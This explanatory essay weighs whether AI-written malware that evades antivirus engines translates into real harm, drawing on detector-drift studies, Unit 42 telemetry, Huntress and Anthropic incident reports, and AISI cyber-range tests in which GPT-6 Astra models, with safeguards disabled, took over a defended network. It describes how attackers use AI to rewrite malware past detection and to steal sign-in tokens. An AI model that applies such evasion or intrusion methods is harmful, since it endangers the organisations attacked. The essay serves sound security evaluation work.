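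Still, the least toxic models in HELM stayed near the top, and many scores moved only slightly. Pozzobon and colleagues worked for Cohere and its research arm, but Cohere's models held the first places both before and after the rescoring, so the company had little to gain from this result. The study is good evidence that a changing detector can reorder a published ranking, but it can't show how large the effect would be on VirusTotal, which combines dozens of engines and passes the test files to their vendors.

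The study was also possible only because other researchers had published the texts. Without those texts, the team could have seen that Perspective had changed but not how the change affected the models' ranks.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and it will not help users move to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to recalculate some results after the closure, but nobody will be able to score a new model's output on the same scale. Researchers also can't use the archive to recover the versions of Perspective behind older papers,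 because it holds only the scores the service gave when the team collected them.

Perspective was unusually open for a commercial service. Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, some training data and its own tests for bias. Hartmann and colleagues warn against assuming that closed competitors are better just because less is known about their faults. Antivirus vendors disclose far less about their engines. VirusTotal, which Google also owns, shows no sign of closing, and its founder promised in October 2025 that it would remain open to the community. But if Google withdrew access, a long series of VirusTotal results would end, and no other service could continue it with the same engines and settings.

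### Detectors that stay the same

The main remedy is to use a fixed version of a detector. Hartmann and colleagues recommend models that anyone can download, with clear version numbers, instead of closed online services. Researchers can test email with a fixed copy of SpamAssassin, and they could test malware with a fixed copy of a research detector such as MalConv. If malware from a newer AI model evaded the detector more often, the difference would have to come from the samples, because the detector had not changed.

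Version numbers help only if people maintain them. Contributors to lm-evaluation-harness, software for testing language models, give a test a new number whenever they make a change that would affect comparisons, and record the date and the reason. By contrast, Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI offers its free content-moderation model under a name ending in "latest", so the model behind the name may change. A researcher who recorded only that name would not know which model had produced a score.

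A fixed detector becomes less relevant over time. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Perspective needed updates, because people invent new slurs and coded insults. They objected that Jigsaw didn't number the updates or keep the old versions available. A frozen copy from 2020 would have given repeatable scores, but it would have kept treating that sentence about arthropods as toxic. Malware changes too, and attackers have a strong incentive to change it. If an AI model in 2028 can evade a detector from 2024, that is only weak evidence that it can evade the products people use by then.

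A detector that everyone can download is also an easier target. The files altered by He and colleagues evaded MalConv, the detector their system was built to beat, more often than they evaded outside engines. A high score against a fixed detector may therefore reflect how closely someone has studied it.

Pozzobon and colleagues propose a way to keep using a service that changes. A benchmark's maintainers would submit the same control texts each time they added a language model, and rescore all the earlier models if the control texts' scores had changed. This works less well for malware, since verdicts on the control files might change only because vendors had become familiar with those files.

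A study that uses both a fixed detector and live engines helps readers tell whether a change in results came from the AI model or from the detectors. If a new AI model's malware evades the fixed detector more often than the previous model's did, but does no better against live engines, the malware has probably changed in a way that vendors can already handle. If it evades the fixed detector as often as before but the live engines less often, the engines have probably improved. A reader who saw only the live result might credit the AI developer with making a safer model.

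## Whether evading detectors goes with harm

An evasion result describes only one step of an attack, even if other teams can repeat it exactly. An attacker has to get the malware to a victim, keep security software from blocking it, have it work as intended, and then use it to gain money, secrets or control. How much harm better evasion causes therefore depends on how often attacks fail at the other steps.

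### The steps between a file and a victim

The table uses invented rates to show what happens to 100,000 attempted attacks. Its last row combines two steps: the malware works as intended, and the attacker reaches the goal.

| Step | Share of attacks that get through | Attacks left | Attacks left if twice as many pass the defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Delivery to a victim | 10 percent | 10,000 | 10,000 |
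| Passing the defenses | 20 percent, or 40 percent if doubled | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Success after that | 5 percent | 100 | 200 |

The doubling raises the share of attempts that succeed from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent. Twice as many victims is serious, although 99.8 percent of attempts still fail. Perfect evasion would raise the success rate to only 0.5 percent, because most attempts would still fail at the other steps.

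The number of attempts matters as much as the evasion rate. If AI made attacks so cheap that criminals launched ten times as many, ten times as many would succeed at the same evasion rate. A study that scans AI-written files can't measure this effect. The evasion rate it does measure also differs from the 20 percent in the table, because complete security products stop many files that a scan misses.

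An attack can also do harm without achieving the attacker's goal. *Fake AI, real malware*, a review of a year of incidents by the security company Sophos, describes ransomware, possibly written by AI, that encrypted its own ransom note. The victim couldn't read the demand, so the attacker had little chance of collecting a ransom, but the victim's files would still have been locked.

### When the steps are not independent

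Multiplying the three rates is valid if each one is the share of attacks that pass a step, out of those that passed the previous one. But researchers usually have to take the rates from different studies. Anyone who doubles the second rate and leaves the third at 5 percent assumes that the additional attacks are as likely to succeed as the earlier ones.

Suppose that experts launched 1,000 of the 2,000 attacks that passed the defenses and succeeded in 90, while novices launched the other 1,000 and succeeded in 10. AI then gets another 2,000 attacks past the defenses. If novices launched all of these and still succeed 1 percent of the time, the total number of successful attacks rises from 100 to 120. If experts launched them all and still succeed 9 percent of the time, it rises to 280. The simple multiplication gives 200 in both cases.

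AI may also change more than one rate. An AI model that helps a novice get past the defenses might then help them find valuable data. If it doubled the third rate as well as the second, 0.4 percent of attempts would succeed. But rewriting malware can break it, and it may then pass the defenses more often while succeeding less often.

### Twelve files out of 405

To find out how much AI-linked malware reaches real computers, Unit 42 collected 405 files from its own analysis service, VirusTotal and published research (McBroom, 2026, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*). It included a file if AI was part of how the malware worked, how it reached victims or merely how it was branded. The set therefore ranged from ransomware driven by a language model to cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in their filenames.

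The group then searched for the hash of each file in its telemetry from customers' computers and networks.

| Records searched | Period | Files found |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' computers | December 2024 to June 2025 | 12 of 405 (3 percent) |
| Files that customers' firewalls and computers sent for analysis | June 2024 to June 2025 | About 15 to 20 of 405 (about 4 percent) |
| Alerts for the files seen on computers | Not stated | 12 of 12 |

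Most of the other files were demonstrations, samples that security teams used to test their own defenses, or ordinary malware with AI branding. Some of the ransomware demanded payment to an address that nobody could have withdrawn money from. Many files had been uploaded just once, by a security company or a university.

These details support Unit 42's main conclusion that public collections make AI malware look far more common than it is in real attacks. Evasion research adds to the problem, since a study such as *MalGEN* can put hundreds of new samples on VirusTotal with no criminal involved.

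The 12 files seen on computers belonged to five families of malware. Eight were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers believe its developer wrote partly with AI. (The article's text gives the number as seven, but its list has eight, which is the number needed to reach 12.) The other four were a fake recipe app, a fake Dropbox installer, a program that steals information, and a component disguised as part of an antivirus product.

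The recipe app reached more than 50 organizations and set off over 9,600 alerts. Static detection did not flag it at first, but behavioral detection and the company's cloud service did. Unit 42 reports that it never ran successfully on a protected computer. A study that tested only static detection could have counted this file as an evasion, although it apparently did no harm to these customers.

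The app also shows why the 3 percent, which counts distinct files, doesn't measure attacks. A file that reaches 50 organizations counts the same as one that reaches a single computer.

### How far the telemetry can be trusted

Unit 42 belongs to the company that sells the products, and the article recommends them at the beginning and the end. The counts may still be right, but outsiders can't check them, and the company benefits from the conclusion that its existing products are enough.

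A more serious problem is that the endpoint records end in June 2025, 14 months before the study came out, so any file that first appeared after that month could not be among the 12. Unit 42 doesn't report how many of the 405 files are that recent. If 200 were, the share found on computers would be 12 of the remaining 205, or about 6 percent. The records also end before the large improvement in AI's hacking ability that Sperisen and colleagues measured in 2026.

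Searching by hash finds only exact copies, because any change to a file changes its hash. The study includes FunkSec, whose developer built at least seven versions in the first six days of January 2025. An eighth version that nobody had added to the list would have counted as absent even if it was on a customer's computer. This method would find almost none of the malware that AI rewrites for each victim.

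The broad definition of AI malware can distort the 3 percent figure in either direction because it includes files that only used an AI brand. Such files raise the figure if they reached a customer and lower it if they did not. The fake antivirus component, for example, is among the 12 because it accompanied AI-branded lures, although there was no sign that AI wrote it.

The set probably lacks AI-written malware that nobody recognized as such. In Mirko Zorz's interview *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), the analyst Lindsay Kaye explains that AI-written scripts often have tidy comments describing each function. Compiling the code into a program removes these comments, which are one of the clearest signs of AI.

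The set also included only files that somebody had already found, so the alert rate would look high even if the products often missed malware that nobody had noticed. An alert doesn't prove that the product prevented all damage, either. Unit 42 reports that its products blocked every sample, but it also mentions alerts for FunkSec versions that "executed" on computers, and doesn't explain how far they got.

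Chance adds further uncertainty. If the 405 files were a random sample of AI-linked malware, the true share reaching these computers could be roughly 2 to 5 percent. The perfect alert rate is based on only 12 files. A product that flagged 74 percent of such files would still flag 12 in a row nearly 3 percent of the time, so a true rate near 74 percent is barely compatible with the result.

Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the 12 files as independent. A product that recognizes one version of FunkSec will probably recognize the others. Counting each of the five families once gives five alerts out of five, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 48 percent.

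Unit 42's statement that the AI component "does not evade detection" goes beyond this evidence. In its own JavaScript experiment, code rewritten by AI usually got past one of the company's detectors. The two results are compatible because the newer study concerned complete products and files already in circulation. Together they suggest that AI can help malware get past one layer of a product, and that few known examples had got past all the layers by mid-2025.

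### An AI-written script in a real intrusion

Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* also provides evidence, from after Unit 42's records end. It describes an intrusion that the security company investigated on June 3, 2026. An attacker used stolen login details to reach a Windows server and, within minutes, ran an AI-written script that listed the users and computers on the victim's network. About half an hour later, the attacker installed a legitimate bulk-copying program that criminals often use to steal data.

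Huntress has good reasons for attributing the script to AI. Its title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker had repeatedly pasted error messages into a chatbot. The script also contained an example server name that the attacker should have replaced, and it created a nicely formatted report that a thief had no obvious need for.

This is a real case of AI-written code helping an attacker inside a victim's network. It also supports the objection to searching by hash. Huntress expects that nobody will use this exact script again, so a search for its hash in other companies' records would find nothing, even if criminals were using hundreds of similar scripts.

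But the case is weak evidence that AI caused the harm. The attacker got in with a stolen login, and non-AI tools for exploring a network already existed; the attacker used one later in the intrusion. Huntress emphasizes that the attack followed a familiar pattern. It doesn't report whether antivirus software missed the script or how much data the attacker took, so the case can't be used to link evasion to damage. Huntress also sells a monitoring service, which it presents in the article as the kind of protection that would catch such attacks.

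Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI to rewrite its malware after security products had detected it. Unit 42's 12 alerts show little about how products perform against attackers who respond to detection. A scan in which most engines flag a file can also overstate safety, because the attacker may rewrite the file once it is detected.

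### Harm that leaves no file to scan

Some attacks involve little or no malware. The same September 2026 report describes thefts by suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. The attackers broke into a software provider and used its systems to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, they also copied more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens, which keep users logged in, from over 40 organizations.

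Someone who signs in with a stolen token looks like its rightful owner and can often download data through the service's normal functions. The provider might notice unusual activity, but an antivirus engine has no malicious file to flag. An AI model could therefore be very useful for this kind of theft even if every engine on VirusTotal recognized the malware it wrote.

Anthropic selected its most notable cases and says they are not typical of misuse, so we can't tell from them how common such thefts are. It also doesn't name the victims, so the numbers are hard to check. Still, one such case is enough to show that a low evasion rate doesn't make a model safe.

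### Attacks on defended test networks

Researchers can get closer to measuring harm by letting an AI model attack a whole network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026). Zero Energy, which AISI built with the security company SpecterOps, simulates a fictional research company's network. The network ran automated endpoint protection, and AISI did not plant a weakness for the models to find.

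Each model started with a network connection but no login details. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zeljka Zorz, 2026) gives the typical times and costs, and *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the number of runs.

| OpenAI model | Runs in which it reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
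|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11; an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a time far below the 15.4-hour median, so it may refer to the fastest run.

This is much stronger evidence of danger than a count of undetected files, because the two newer models completed a series of steps while defenses were running. The older model's failures show that the network wasn't trivially easy to attack. As with Unit 42's alerts, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate of about 74 percent, but even that would be high for an attacker.

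However, the defenses were weaker than a well-protected company's. The endpoint protection could act automatically, but no security team read its alerts and no person or AI responded to them. In a real company, 15 hours might be long enough for someone to notice an intrusion and shut it down. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation.

A configuration mistake let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the computers outside those systems. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could make them do. Because each model started with a connection to the network, the test left out the delivery step, where most of the attacks in the invented example failed.

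*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses a design that could show how much active defenders affect an attacker's success. The researchers first confirmed that their AI attacker could take over every machine on undefended practice networks. They then compared its performance on other networks with and without AI agents defending them. If, for example, an attacker succeeded in 90 percent of runs without defenders and 30 percent with them, the defenders would most likely explain the drop, because everything else was the same. They also tried several defensive strategies, so a result need not depend on just one.

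### Trials of whether AI helps people attack

A test network shows what an AI model can do by itself, but not how much it helps people. The randomized trial that Aguirre and colleagues ran for AISI measured that help and found mostly insignificant gains.

AI improved novices' results most on the first questions of each attack, and the researchers think it gave them basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. If the same is true of real criminals, AI may increase harm partly by getting more people to attempt attacks. The number of successful attacks could then rise even if AI-written malware were no harder to detect than other malware.

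AI also seemed to save time. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not statistically significant. Speed could matter on a defended network, where faster attacks leave less time to respond, but the trial had no defenders and so could not test this.

The trial also measured refusals by models, an obstacle that evasion studies often leave out. Half of the participants with access to AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those participants needed at least three further attempts. *MalGEN* shows what happens to malware after a model has written it, but because it used only open models, it doesn't show how hard it would be for a person to get a commercial model to write it.

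In their follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues measured what newer AI agents could do by themselves and did not repeat the comparison between people with and without AI. They noticed that one AI model had built on the progress another had left behind on a target system, which saved it time and money. When several agents attack the same system in turn, the later ones may therefore look more capable than they are.

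### Incident records

Records of real misuse avoid the artificial conditions of a laboratory. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It identified them through automated checks and its own investigations, and summarized what each account had done. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3 percent of the accounts, or about 560, used AI to write malware or other attack tools.

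This is good evidence that many attackers want AI's help with malware, but not that the malware worked. Some of those users may have been stopped before they attacked anyone, while others may have used a second AI service that Anthropic can't see. The study also omits accounts that Anthropic failed to identify, which may have belonged to the more careful attackers.

Security companies see attacks from the victim's side, when victims report problems or products raise alerts. Sophos reviewed incidents from July 2025 to June 2026, the year after Unit 42's records end. Its analysts had tagged 86 cases as involving AI. The reviewers found that 34 were genuine attacks, 25 were harmless AI tools for programmers that had set off behavioral detection, and 27 only happened to mention AI. They added four cases from other investigations, bringing the number of genuine attacks to 38.

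In 35 of the 38 cases, attackers abused AI products or brands, mostly by offering fake versions of popular software. In the other three, attackers used or appeared to use AI to build their tools. These results cover a more recent period than Unit 42's and fit its finding that much "AI malware" is ordinary malware under an AI name. But Sophos could count only the AI use that left traces, so three is a minimum. The 25 false alarms are also a drawback of behavioral detection.

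The clearest of the three cases began at a financial company, on a device that Sophos wasn't monitoring. The attacker had used an AI coding agent to build a program for controlling other people's computers. When the attacker moved to monitored computers, behavioral detection flagged the program on arrival. The attacker got in without having to evade Sophos's products because the first device didn't have them. Scanning a program, even with many engines, can't measure the weakness created by an unprotected device.

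### Linking verdicts to damage

None of these sources reports both how many engines missed a file and how much damage that file did. A company that responds to security incidents could collect this information by saving VirusTotal's first verdicts on the malware it finds, then recording what happened to each victim. The figures below are invented.

| Verdict on the first day | Files that reached a computer | Files that caused damage |
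|---|---|---|
| No engine flagged the file | 200 | 20 (10 percent) |
| At least one engine flagged the file | 800 | 16 (2 percent) |

Here, the undetected files caused damage five times as often as the detected ones, so evasion does go with harm. But evasion may not be the cause. Skilled attackers might write malware that is harder to detect and also choose their victims better, in which case their files would do more damage even if engines flagged them. The company could check this by comparing detected and undetected files from the same attackers. If the difference disappeared, the attackers' skill would be the more likely explanation, and an AI model that only made a novice's files harder to detect would add less harm than we would expect from the table.
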